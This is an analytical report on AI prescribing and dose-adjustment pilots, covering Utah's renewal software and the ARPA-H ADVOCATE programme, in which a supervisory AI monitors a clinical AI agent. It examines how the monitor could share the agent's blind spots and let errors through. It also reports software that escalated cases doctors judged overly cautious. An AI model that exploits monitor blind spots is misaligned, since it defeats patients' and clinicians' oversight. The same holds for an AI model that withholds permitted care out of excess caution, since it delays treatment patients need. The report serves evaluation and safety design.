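In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

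For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Software recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Software recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Software escalated, and the doctor found this appropriate | 193 |
| Software escalated, and the doctor found this overly cautious | 87 |

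The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the 91% agreement rate came from 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%, compared with 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000.

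The 97% figure makes the software look better than the 91% figure does, partly because second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. They could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with only 83% of the software's recommendations.

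Many of the disagreements may have been harmless. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement, none higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the risk to ordinary users.

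Excessive caution makes patients wait and takes up doctors' attention, but it is the safer way for new software to err. The state wrote that it was not "rushing" to make the software less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the software will start approving cases that it used to escalate, and the earlier agreement rate will be weak evidence of how well it handles them. The state should therefore treat a large adjustment as a reason to repeat phase one for the affected drugs.

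### Legion's stricter thresholds

Utah's second renewal agreement is with Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic. The clinic's software renews long-term psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for stable patients. Like Doctronic's, it cannot start a drug or change a dose. It also cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence). It escalates a case if the patient reports suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or a pregnancy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, the clinic tells patients clearly that AI is involved, and they can ask for a human reviewer at any time.

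The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set three stages of review for Legion's prescription renewals. In the first, doctors approve 250 renewals in advance, and the software must agree with them more than 98% of the time. In the second, doctors review the next 1,000 renewals afterwards, and the agreement rate must be above 99%. In the third, review is limited to random monthly samples. The state's descriptions of the pilot do not give the stage that Legion has reached.

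These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would have failed the first threshold whether the state used the 91% or the 97% figure.

Even careful doctors may not agree with one another often enough to meet a higher threshold. Officials reported in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the Medical Licensing Board, that doctors agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors reviewing the same renewals agree 91% of the time, software that perfectly copied one of them would still agree with the other only 91% of the time.

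Legion's agreement rate could exceed 98% because its cases are simpler, its software is better or its reviewers follow a detailed common rule. Its reviewers could also have stopped looking closely, which automation bias and the company's interest in reaching the next stage both make more likely. The agreement rate alone cannot show whether the program is good or the reviewers are inattentive. Planting errors, or having doctors record their own decisions before seeing the software's, would help show which is the case.

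The thresholds also give every disagreement the same weight. Legion could fail because of five minor differences of opinion, but its agreement rate would pass with four disagreements, even if the drug was dangerous for all four patients.

### Errors that the software and the doctor share

Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a bipolar diagnosis from another doctor, the software may renew an antidepressant that could trigger mania. The reviewer, who sees the same incomplete history, may approve the renewal, and the case then counts as agreement between the reviewer and the software.

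A full medical record would catch some of these errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what pharmacy records lack, including kidney tests, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes from recent hospital stays. The office considered requiring access to the full record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share it or book a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline.

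The office gave several reasons for not requiring a record. Busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. Requiring a record would also exclude some of the people the service is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most.

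That last argument is the weakest. The memo says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes blood tests for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposes questions about bleeding before every renewal, up-to-date laboratory results and a visit to a doctor after about 90 days. These sensible precautions show that some drugs on the list do need information that a pharmacy record cannot provide. The memo itself says that up-to-date records are most useful in long-term illness, which most of Doctronic's patients have.

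The comparison with ordinary clinics is less convincing because no one knows how often their renewals harm patients. The office acknowledges that national data are limited on how carefully clinicians review renewals. A fair test would compare hospital admissions, missed doses and harmful side effects between patients who renew through Doctronic and similar patients who renew through their usual clinic.

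### What 250 or 1,000 cases can prove

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be well above zero, because rare errors may not turn up in so few cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

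This calculation assumes that doctors notice every serious error. The last column of the table shows the results if they notice only 60%, the rate used in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations.

| Cases with no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if doctors notice 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A perfect result in phase one would therefore be compatible with 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals, more than the nine per 1,000 that Doximity found when it asked general AI models about doses. Software that made nine serious errors per 1,000 renewals would have about a 10% chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error.

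A perfect phase two would provide stronger evidence, but if the service then grew to 100,000 renewals a year, an error rate of 0.3% would mean 300 serious errors a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does and how many patients would otherwise have run out of their medicine.

Utah's change to the Doctronic agreement helps here. If there were nine groups of medicines, phase one would cover 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250. But each group would still have only 250, and one dangerous drug might account for just a few of them. The prescriptions may also come from fewer than 250 people, since many of Doctronic's patients renew a second or third medicine. If the software misses a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with each of that patient's drugs.

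### How often a sample finds a rare error

Phase three is a weaker check because most renewals get no review. Suppose Doctronic processes 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. The table shows how likely doctors are to find at least one of these errors, assuming they recognise every one they see.

| Share of renewals reviewed | Chance of finding an error in one month | Chance in one year | Errors made before a 95% chance of finding one |
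|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | Almost certain | 3 |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 30 |
| 5% | 5% | 45% | 60 |

About 12 patients a year would receive a seriously wrong renewal, and doctors reviewing a 10% sample would have a 30% chance of seeing none of them. Doctors would need to review about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. Reviewing that many at 10% would take 30,000 renewals, or two and a half years at this pace.

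Sampling is also a slow way to detect that software has become worse. If an update raised the error rate from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000, the first monthly sample of 100 would have only a 39% chance of including an error, and a single error would not prove that the rate had risen.

Doctors would find more errors with the same number of reviews if they chose cases by risk. They could check every blood thinner renewal and every case where the patient has several new medicines, but only a few allergy tablet renewals. They would still need to check a small random sample of the rest to find unexpected problems. Utah also relies on complaints, pharmacists and reports of harm, which can reveal errors in renewals that doctors don't review. But Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about, and a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

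### The pilots approved in October 2026

In October 2026 the state announced agreements with three more companies. Of these, August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Neither had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than the renewal pilots because its software can issue a first prescription. It treats mild and moderate acne in adults with creams and gels. The software assesses photographs of the patient's face along with their answers, then picks from treatments the company has approved in advance. It cannot prescribe tablets, and it must block or escalate patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18, or who have severe acne. The state calls these conditions "hard stops".

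Accounts of Nolla's stages differ:

| Stage | Utah's FAQ | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two independent doctors approve every prescription | One doctor approves every prescription, for 100 patients |
| Two | Weekly later review | Daily later review, for 500 patients |
| Three | Monthly review of at least 10% | Weekly review of a sample |

The pilot began in stage one and runs until 5 October 2027. The state says it can leave that stage only if the software's recommendations match doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and the software misses no hard stops. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

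Counting missed hard stops separately improves on Legion's thresholds because it distinguishes a dangerous error from a difference of opinion. But few patients may have one of these conditions. If ten of the first 100 patients do and the software stops all ten, the result is still compatible with a future miss rate of up to 26%. Nolla could test this more thoroughly by running the software on hundreds of invented patients who should trigger a hard stop.

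Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also contracted with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to check the companies' claims by testing tools and reporting back. For Nolla and Expect Fitness, auditors and academic health organisations will examine de-identified records of the software's decisions and try to break its safeguards. A severe injury or critical failure must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every case. That rule is valuable because a pilot can otherwise reduce review gradually without anyone deciding when to restore it.

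### Objections and replies

The best-known objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose doctors and other clinicians advise the state on medical licences. The board wrote on 20 April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal and adjust the dose if necessary, because patients might otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. It recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

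The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare, in *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, that doctors oversaw every prescription in the first phase and would remain involved afterwards.

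This was a good answer for phase one but a poor one for later phases, in which doctors will see a renewal only after the patient may have started taking the tablets, or not at all. The board's argument also has a weakness, because many ordinary renewals involve no real reassessment. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and the state now presents new proposals to the board's members before approving them. The state had about 40 proposals waiting when it asked the board for help.

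Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised different concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She wrote that the contract leaves it unclear how far Doctronic is accountable if an error injures a patient. She was also concerned about "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a product after regulators have approved it, without facing the same scrutiny again. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the analysis also found little evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation.

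The concern about evidence was fair. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study comparing its software with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but the company's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. Independent evaluation has now begun, and the state lists Mello among its advisers.

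The agreement always preserved patients' right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed that Doctronic remove the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. The office also requires companies to carry malpractice insurance or cover the risk themselves.

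Each renewal carries a doctor's name, even if the doctor never saw it. The state has promised not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the software. That seems fair, since the doctors could not have prevented any errors in them. But it also means that patients and pharmacists can use the name to know whom to contact, not as evidence that anyone checked the prescription.

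Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether Utah can authorise these pilots by itself. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, she told ASCO AI in Oncology. Nolla's software may be a medical device that needs FDA review, and federal law may allow only licensed humans to prescribe. Utah replies that its agreements cover only state law and do not interfere with the FDA, which is true but does not answer Gerke's questions.

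*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the pilots, though that is not formal permission.

### From pilots to a permanent law

On 24 November 2026 the state published a draft bill that would replace one-off agreements with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI:

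- Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed clinician decides.
- Directive systems act before a clinician reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review".

Meaningful review requires a clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Doctronic's first phase could meet that definition if the doctors review each case properly. In the second phase, doctors still review every renewal, but too late to meet the definition. A monthly sample could not meet it either.

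The draft is open to comment and has no bill number yet. Its categories would also suit software that changes doses. The Stanford insulin assistant, which adjusted doses under a protocol that a clinician had chosen for each patient, would probably be a directive system. Software that chose its own rule for raising the dose, without a clinician checking the result first, would be an autonomous one.

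## Heart failure and blood pressure: AI agents that adjust doses between visits

Utah's renewal software can continue a prescription but cannot change the dose. A US government programme called ADVOCATE is now paying companies to build software that can. The programme starts with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly or fills too poorly to meet the body's needs. The software would also manage high blood pressure in these patients.

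### Why these conditions attract automation

In the form of heart failure that researchers have studied most, the heart's main chamber squeezes too weakly. Doctors treat it with four kinds of drug:

- ACE inhibitors, such as ramipril, and related drugs relax the blood vessels.
- Beta blockers slow the heart and shield it from stress hormones.
- Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (MRAs), such as spironolactone, block a hormone that makes the body retain salt.
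- SGLT2 inhibitors, first developed for diabetes, make the kidneys pass more sugar and salt.

SGLT2 inhibitors usually need only one dose level. Patients start the other three kinds of drug at low doses and increase them in steps, but few reach the top dose. Only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four kinds, according to a company figure in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026).

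Much of the problem is a shortage of staff. At every step, someone has to contact the patient, check the readings and often order a blood test, and 1,454 of the 3,143 counties in the United States have no practising cardiologist. High blood pressure creates similar work for general practices. Both conditions suit software because patients can take many of the relevant measurements at home and guidelines set out most of the steps.

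Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that one wrong dose adjustment can send a heart failure patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

### Readings that allow or block a step

A trial called STRONG-HF provides a clear example of a titration protocol. Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues (2022) enrolled 1,078 patients who had just been in hospital with heart failure. In the intensive group, doctors prescribed about half the target doses before discharge and aimed for full doses two weeks later. They examined patients and tested their blood one, two, three and six weeks after discharge. These results held back the next increase:

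| Result at the visit | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Systolic (upper) blood pressure below 95 mmHg | Does not raise the beta blocker or the ACE inhibitor |
| Heart rate below 55 beats a minute | Does not raise the beta blocker |
| Potassium above 5.0 mmol/L | Does not raise the ACE inhibitor or the MRA |
| Kidney filtration rate (eGFR) below 30 | Does not raise the ACE inhibitor or the MRA |
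| NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, more than 10% above its level before discharge | Does not raise the beta blocker, and considers more diuretic |

If a man has a systolic pressure of 104, a heart rate of 62, a potassium of 5.2, an eGFR of 48 and a stable NT-proBNP, his doctor can raise the beta blocker dose that day but must wait until his potassium falls before raising the ramipril or spironolactone.

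European heart failure guidelines recommend stopping an ACE inhibitor and seeking specialist advice if potassium rises above 5.5. They accept values up to 5.5, so a cardiologist might reasonably raise this man's ramipril even though the trial's rule would not.

Software could apply the whole table instantly, but it would have more trouble checking whether the readings are right, whether the man has taken his tablets and whether he has been vomiting since the blood test.

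### What people and fixed rules have achieved

STRONG-HF, which did not use AI, shows how much patients can benefit from faster titration. After 180 days, 15.2% of the intensive group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% in usual care. By day 90, 55% of the intensive group were on full doses of an ACE inhibitor or related drug, compared with 2% in usual care. Side effects were more common in the intensive group (41% against 29%), but serious ones were about equally common in both groups.

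Nurses can also run such programmes. EMJ's *Nurse Coordinated Heart Failure Care Improves Outcomes* (2026) reports on TIME-HF, a trial of nurse-led care supported by mobile technology. More patients survived without a hospital stay over two years, and deaths from heart failure fell by 22%.

For blood pressure, British researchers have tested how much of the decision a doctor can make in advance. McManus, Little and colleagues (2021) ran the HOME BP trial with 622 patients whose pressure was too high despite treatment. It worked as follows:

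1. The doctor planned three changes of medicine for the patient at the start.
2. The patient measured their blood pressure at home for a week each month and entered the readings on a website.
3. If the average was above target two months running, the website advised the doctor to make the next planned change.
4. The doctor issued the prescription, usually without an appointment.

After a year, systolic pressure had fallen from about 152 to 138 mmHg in this group and to 142 mmHg with usual care. The adjusted difference was 3.4 mmHg (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.1). Side effects were similar in both groups. The benefit is modest for one patient but useful across a population, because lower pressure prevents strokes.

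An earlier trial by McManus and colleagues, TASMINH2, gave patients more control. Patients agreed a plan with their doctor and, when their readings stayed high, requested the next change themselves without another consultation. After a year, their systolic pressure had fallen by 5.4 mmHg more than that of patients in usual care. Leg swelling, a known side effect of some blood pressure drugs, affected 32% of them and 22% of patients in usual care. The two trials enrolled different patients, so the larger effect does not prove that giving patients control works better. Together, the trials suggest that a doctor who approves a plan at the start can safely skip the appointment before each change.

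Software has since taken over more of the calculation in heart failure. DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy*, randomised 122 US patients to a platform called BiovitalsHF or usual care. Patients weighed themselves daily and measured their blood pressure and heart rate twice a day, and every two weeks the platform sent their clinicians recommended treatment changes. After 90 days, a treatment score from 0 to 8 had risen by 1.72 points with the platform and 0.44 with usual care.

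A second trial, VITAL-HF, lasted six months and enrolled 178 patients. In *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics* (2025), Khan, Sauer and colleagues planned to count healthcare visits for symptoms of low blood pressure, high potassium and angioedema, a dangerous swelling that ACE inhibitors can cause. Innovaccer, which sells the programme, announced in *VITAL-HF Trial Demonstrates Remote Digital Intervention Safely Improves Guideline-Directed Therapy* (2025) that the programme had improved treatment safely.

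Both heart failure trials used a score of prescribed treatment as their main outcome. Higher doses are a sensible early sign of benefit, since STRONG-HF linked rapid titration to fewer deaths and admissions. But STRONG-HF patients also had frequent examinations and blood tests, so a remote programme that raises doses without them may not match its results.

### A language model with a cardiologist on call

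ASSIST-HF, a British pilot trial, was the first of these to let a language model recommend the doses. In *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization*, Navarese, Leader and colleagues (2026) describe giving GPT-4 a library of heart failure guidelines to search before each answer. They also barred it from raising the doses of certain drugs when blood pressure, heart rate or kidney function was too low or potassium was too high.

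Every two weeks, an administrator with no medical training asked the patient scripted questions and entered the answers and recent blood results. The model then recommended changes. A cardiologist who had no contact with the patient accepted, edited or rejected them during the visit, so approval added almost no delay.

The trial randomised 60 patients for 12 weeks. Those with the assistant ended on better treatment in every drug class, had lower NT-proBNP and went into hospital less often. They also had more frequent visits than patients in usual care, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of regular contact. In *REPLY*, an answer to critics, Navarese (2026) says that the visits were a deliberate part of the design and that the trial did not test autonomous AI.

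The approval record is more informative than those from most of the insulin trials. The cardiologist agreed with every recommendation early in the trial and with 93.4% at the end. Most disagreements arose because the model was too cautious, for instance when potassium was borderline. In those cases, the approval step helped patients get treatment the software would have withheld. However, the group had only 30 patients, too few to show how often the model would make a rare and dangerous error.

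The trial also excluded people with advanced kidney disease or dementia, who are among the patients for whom a wrong dose is most likely and hardest to notice.

### NYU Langone's case for removing the person

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has built an AI assistant for its home blood pressure programme. A person still oversees each dose change. Devin Mann, who directs digital health innovation there, told MedCity News that this oversight will end within five years. Paul Testa, the chief health informatics officer, agreed, saying there was "no reason to" keep a human in that role.

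Testa argues that titration follows established guidelines and uses objective home readings, yet patients can take six to nine months to reach their target because every adjustment needs another contact with the health system. Mann adds that there will never be enough staff to deliver all the care that guidelines recommend. He would have clinicians use the time freed from titration for education, shared decisions and unusual cases.

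The staffing argument is strong, but approval accounts for only part of the delay. HOME BP required two months of high readings before each change, so three changes would have taken six months even if doctors had approved each one immediately. A clinic that wants faster treatment should first check whether its rule requires a longer wait than the drug needs to take effect.

Home readings can also mislead, though a program can ask about cuff size and missed tablets. Cases are harder when the guideline's next step is wrong for the patient, such as an 84-year-old who has started to fall. NYU Langone could test Mann's prediction now by publishing how often its staff change the assistant's recommendations, why, and how long patients wait for them.

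### What ADVOCATE asks for

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, launched its ADVOCATE programme in January 2026. The agency wants the FDA to authorise a "clinical AI agent" that talks to heart patients at any hour and changes their prescriptions. It also wants a second AI, the supervisory agent, to monitor the first.

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited teams to apply, uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" throughout without defining either. In its examples, the agent would manage prescription orders "autonomously" for conditions including high blood pressure and heart failure, and do other work "semi-autonomously with the clinical team". Health systems would decide which high-risk situations require a clinician's approval. An autonomous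 dose change would therefore resemble one made within preset limits, except that an AI would also check it.

ARPA-H wants to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. In its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency told applicants that it preferred more automation and did not require any particular formal method for proving safety.

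The programme does set numerical targets for tests in its first two years:

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical agent's serious error rate | Below 5% | Below 3% |
| Clinical agent's actions that are appropriate, including prescriptions | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Clinical agent's triage that is appropriate | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Supervisory agent's ability to judge the clinical agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
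| Supervisory agent's ability to judge urgency and risk | Above 90% | Above 97% |

The solicitation does not specify whether the serious error rate counts errors per action, per conversation or per patient. If it counts errors per action, a 3% rate would give a patient who needs ten dose changes about a 26% chance of at least one serious error. A 3% rate is also more than three times the rate of serious errors that Doximity found in general AI models' dosing answers. It might be acceptable in a simulation of mostly hard cases, but it would be far too high for routine dose changes without another check.

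The solicitation gives general escalation rules and leaves the details to the teams. The supervisory agent would judge the risks of acting and of doing nothing, then let an action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor would stop it and switch it to a "safe mode". The details of that mode matter because freezing every dose would be safe for a stable patient but dangerous for one whose potassium is climbing. The supervisor must respond within a second by the end of the second year, but the clinician who receives the case has no deadline.

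John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, supports wider access to heart care but says autonomous AI without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety", according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs ADVOCATE, expects the supervisory agent to be harder to build than the clinical one.

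### How the teams divide the work

ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026 and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Three companies will build competing clinical agents.

In Updoc, which grew out of the Stanford insulin assistant, a language model talks to the patient and proposes an action, and rules written by clinicians check the proposal against approved protocols before anything happens. If the model proposed more spironolactone for the man with a potassium of 5.2, a rule like STRONG-HF's would block it. The rule would not help if the record held last month's potassium of 4.6 and nobody had repeated the test, unless another rule required a recent result. Pennic (2026) reports in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* that the company's award is worth up to $9.2 million.

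Atman gives its language model a smaller role, reading records and talking to patients. A fixed engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles makes the clinical decisions. The same inputs should therefore always give the same dose, and a cardiologist can look up the rule behind it. The drawback is that someone must write and maintain the rules, and the engine still depends on the model to record correctly that "a bit wobbly in the mornings" means dizziness. The third company, Tempus AI, will add continuous monitoring to its patient app, Olivia, along with a deeper analysis when a patient's health changes.

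Stanford University will build the supervisor, with three stages that use progressively more computing power:

1. A filter looks for outliers, such as a dose far from what similar patients receive.
2. Fixed rules screen for known dangers.
3. An AI auditor researches the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim.

Reasons for each claim should be easier to check than a single verdict, because a clinician can compare "potassium was 4.6 on Tuesday" with the record. But if the auditor saves computing power by reviewing only cases that the first two stages flag, it will miss errors that look ordinary. For example, doubling ramipril from 5 to 10 mg is a normal step, but it can injure the kidneys of a patient who has had diarrhoea for three days.

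A group led by Duke University and a second group, Kaiser Permanente, will test the agents in practice. The Duke group covers five health systems with large rural populations. Its technical lead, Manesh Patel, said in Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* that AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof". Kaiser Permanente, which has 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, will first run the agents in shadow mode and then in pragmatic randomised trials, which test a treatment in ordinary care.

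Shadow mode tests the agent's first proposed dose change better than later ones. If the agent proposes 10 mg and the doctor keeps the patient on 5 mg, nobody learns how the patient would have responded to 10 mg. The agent's next proposal then starts from the doctor's dose, so even weeks of shadow data don't show what would have happened if the patient had followed the agent's doses throughout. The randomised trials can show this, but ADVOCATE plans them for its final 15 months, after two years of development.

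### Could a supervisory AI replace the approver?

A supervisor has clear advantages in speed and coverage. It can check every dose change with the same care at any hour, and it can act on a potassium result that arrives after the clinic has closed. It can also compare thousands of patients. If an update made the clinical agent worse, the supervisor could notice a pattern within days, while Utah's monthly samples might contain one example of the problem or none.

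Its main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent it watches. ARPA-H recognises the problem and requires the teams to develop and train the two agents independently. But its test of technical independence is whether each agent can work with a different partner without modification. Two agents could pass that test and still share several sources of error:

- They will read the same patient record, so neither may know about an over-the-counter painkiller that it omits.
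- They will learn partly from the same health systems' records and follow the same guidelines.
- They may use the same underlying language model, or models with similar training. ARPA-H ruled out building one from scratch, so every team must start from an existing model.

A human approver who looks only at the screen also has the first of these weaknesses, as the ASSIST-HF cardiologist and Utah's reviewers did. A nurse or doctor who knows the patient or calls them has a real advantage as an approver.

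The rate of errors that reach patients is *e* × *m*, where *e* is the clinical agent's error rate and *m* is the share of those errors that nobody stops. Estimating *m* from a supervisor's average score on test questions can give too low a figure, because the clinical agent may make its errors in the same cases that the supervisor finds hard.

The table applies ADVOCATE's second-year targets to 1,000 dose changes, 30 of them seriously wrong. It assumes that the supervisor flags 95% of the wrong changes and mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones. The doctor's 60% is the same illustrative rate as in the intensive care example.

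| Who checks the changes | Changes a clinician must review | Serious errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every change and stops 60% of errors | 1,000 | 12 |
| The supervisor flags changes, and clinicians stop every flagged error | 77 | 1 or 2 |
| The same, but 10 of the 30 errors are invisible to the supervisor | 68 | 11 |
| The supervisor can see all 30 errors, but clinicians stop only 60% of those it flags | 77 | 13 |

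In the best case, the supervisor is much safer than the doctor and eliminates more than 90% of the reviews. If it can't detect a third of the errors, almost all of the safety gain disappears. The gain disappears entirely if clinicians approve too many of the flagged changes without checking them properly, which could happen because nearly two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. Clinicians reviewing 77 cases instead of 1,000 would have more time for each, so they might well do better than 60%, but ADVOCATE needs to measure that.

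### Measurements that would settle it

The most important number is how often the supervisor misses the clinical agent's real errors. To measure this, clinicians would have to check a random sample of the changes the supervisor let through, using information from outside the record. They could phone the patient, measure the blood pressure again and ask to see all the medicines in the home. By the rule used for Utah's renewals, about 3,000 such checks without a serious error would put the true rate of serious errors among those changes below one in 1,000.

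ADVOCATE could also measure shared errors directly, because it has three clinical agents and one supervisor. If the supervisor missed more errors from agents that use the same underlying model as its own, health systems would have a reason to require different models. The testers should also hide or alter information in simulated cases. For instance, they could remove the latest potassium result and check whether the clinical agent or the supervisor detects that it is missing and requests it.

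Speed needs its own measure, such as the time from a dangerous potassium result to the patient hearing that they should stop a tablet.

The planned randomised trials will compare the agents with usual care and record deaths, hospital admissions, emergency visits and serious side effects, which are much better measures than treatment scores. But usual care is often so slow that an agent could get better results while still making errors a doctor would have caught. Like the insulin trials, these trials cannot show what the approval step contributes.

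Kaiser Permanente could answer that question by adding a third group, in which patients use the same agent but a clinician approves every dose change within a day. Detecting a rise in serious harm from 2% to 3% of patients would take about 3,800 patients in each group. A trial that large is expensive, but ADVOCATE's schedule leaves about two years to plan it before the first patients enrol.

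## Patient consent before a medication change

An approval step determines whether a dose is medically sound, but the patient may still not want it. A man with heart failure might prefer a lower dose of his beta blocker because the full dose leaves him too tired to work. Neither a cardiologist nor a supervisory AI can learn that from his potassium level, so someone has to ask him before changing the dose.

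### What counts as consent

Lawyers and ethicists usually divide informed consent into four elements:

- Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, which means following the choice, relating it to one's own situation, weighing it and stating a preference.
- Information covers the purpose of the treatment, its likely benefits and risks, and the alternatives.
- Understanding means that the patient has grasped the information.
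- Voluntariness means that the patient decides without threats or undue pressure.

A patient's capacity to consent depends on the decision and can change from day to day. A woman with early dementia may be able to decide about a blood pressure tablet in the morning but be too confused to do so by evening. US states differ on how much information a doctor must give. Some require the information a reasonable patient would want, and others require what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

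Consent can be invalid because one element is missing, even if the others are present. Human Rights Watch spoke to an 81-year-old man in a Texas nursing home who had asked staff to stop giving him antipsychotics, drugs for conditions such as schizophrenia. He said they then threatened to remove him from the home. Under that threat, he could not have agreed freely to take the drug, however well staff had explained it.

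### Which dose changes need a new conversation

A patient who agrees to a treatment generally also agrees to the adjustments the doctor described at the start, so doctors don't ask for consent to every tablet. If the ramipril patient's doctor told her the dose might rise to 10 mg and could make her dizzy, her first consent covers the increase. If nobody mentioned an increase, someone should ask for her consent before the dose goes up.

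She also needs a new conversation if the risks or the purpose of the treatment change. For example, if her kidneys have got worse since she agreed to the plan, the 10 mg dose is still within the plan but is riskier than when she agreed to it. A program that checks only whether a dose is below the agreed maximum would miss this, so it should also store the conditions under which she agreed.

Dose reductions usually need less discussion, though some carry risks of their own. Lowering an antidepressant too quickly can cause withdrawal symptoms, for instance.

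### The federal rules for nursing homes

US nursing homes have unusually detailed consent rules for psychiatric drugs because many homes have used them to keep residents quiet. The FDA also requires antipsychotics to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, that they raise the risk of death among older people with dementia. In the trials behind the warning, about 4.5% of patients on the drugs died over roughly ten weeks, compared with 2.6% of those on a placebo.

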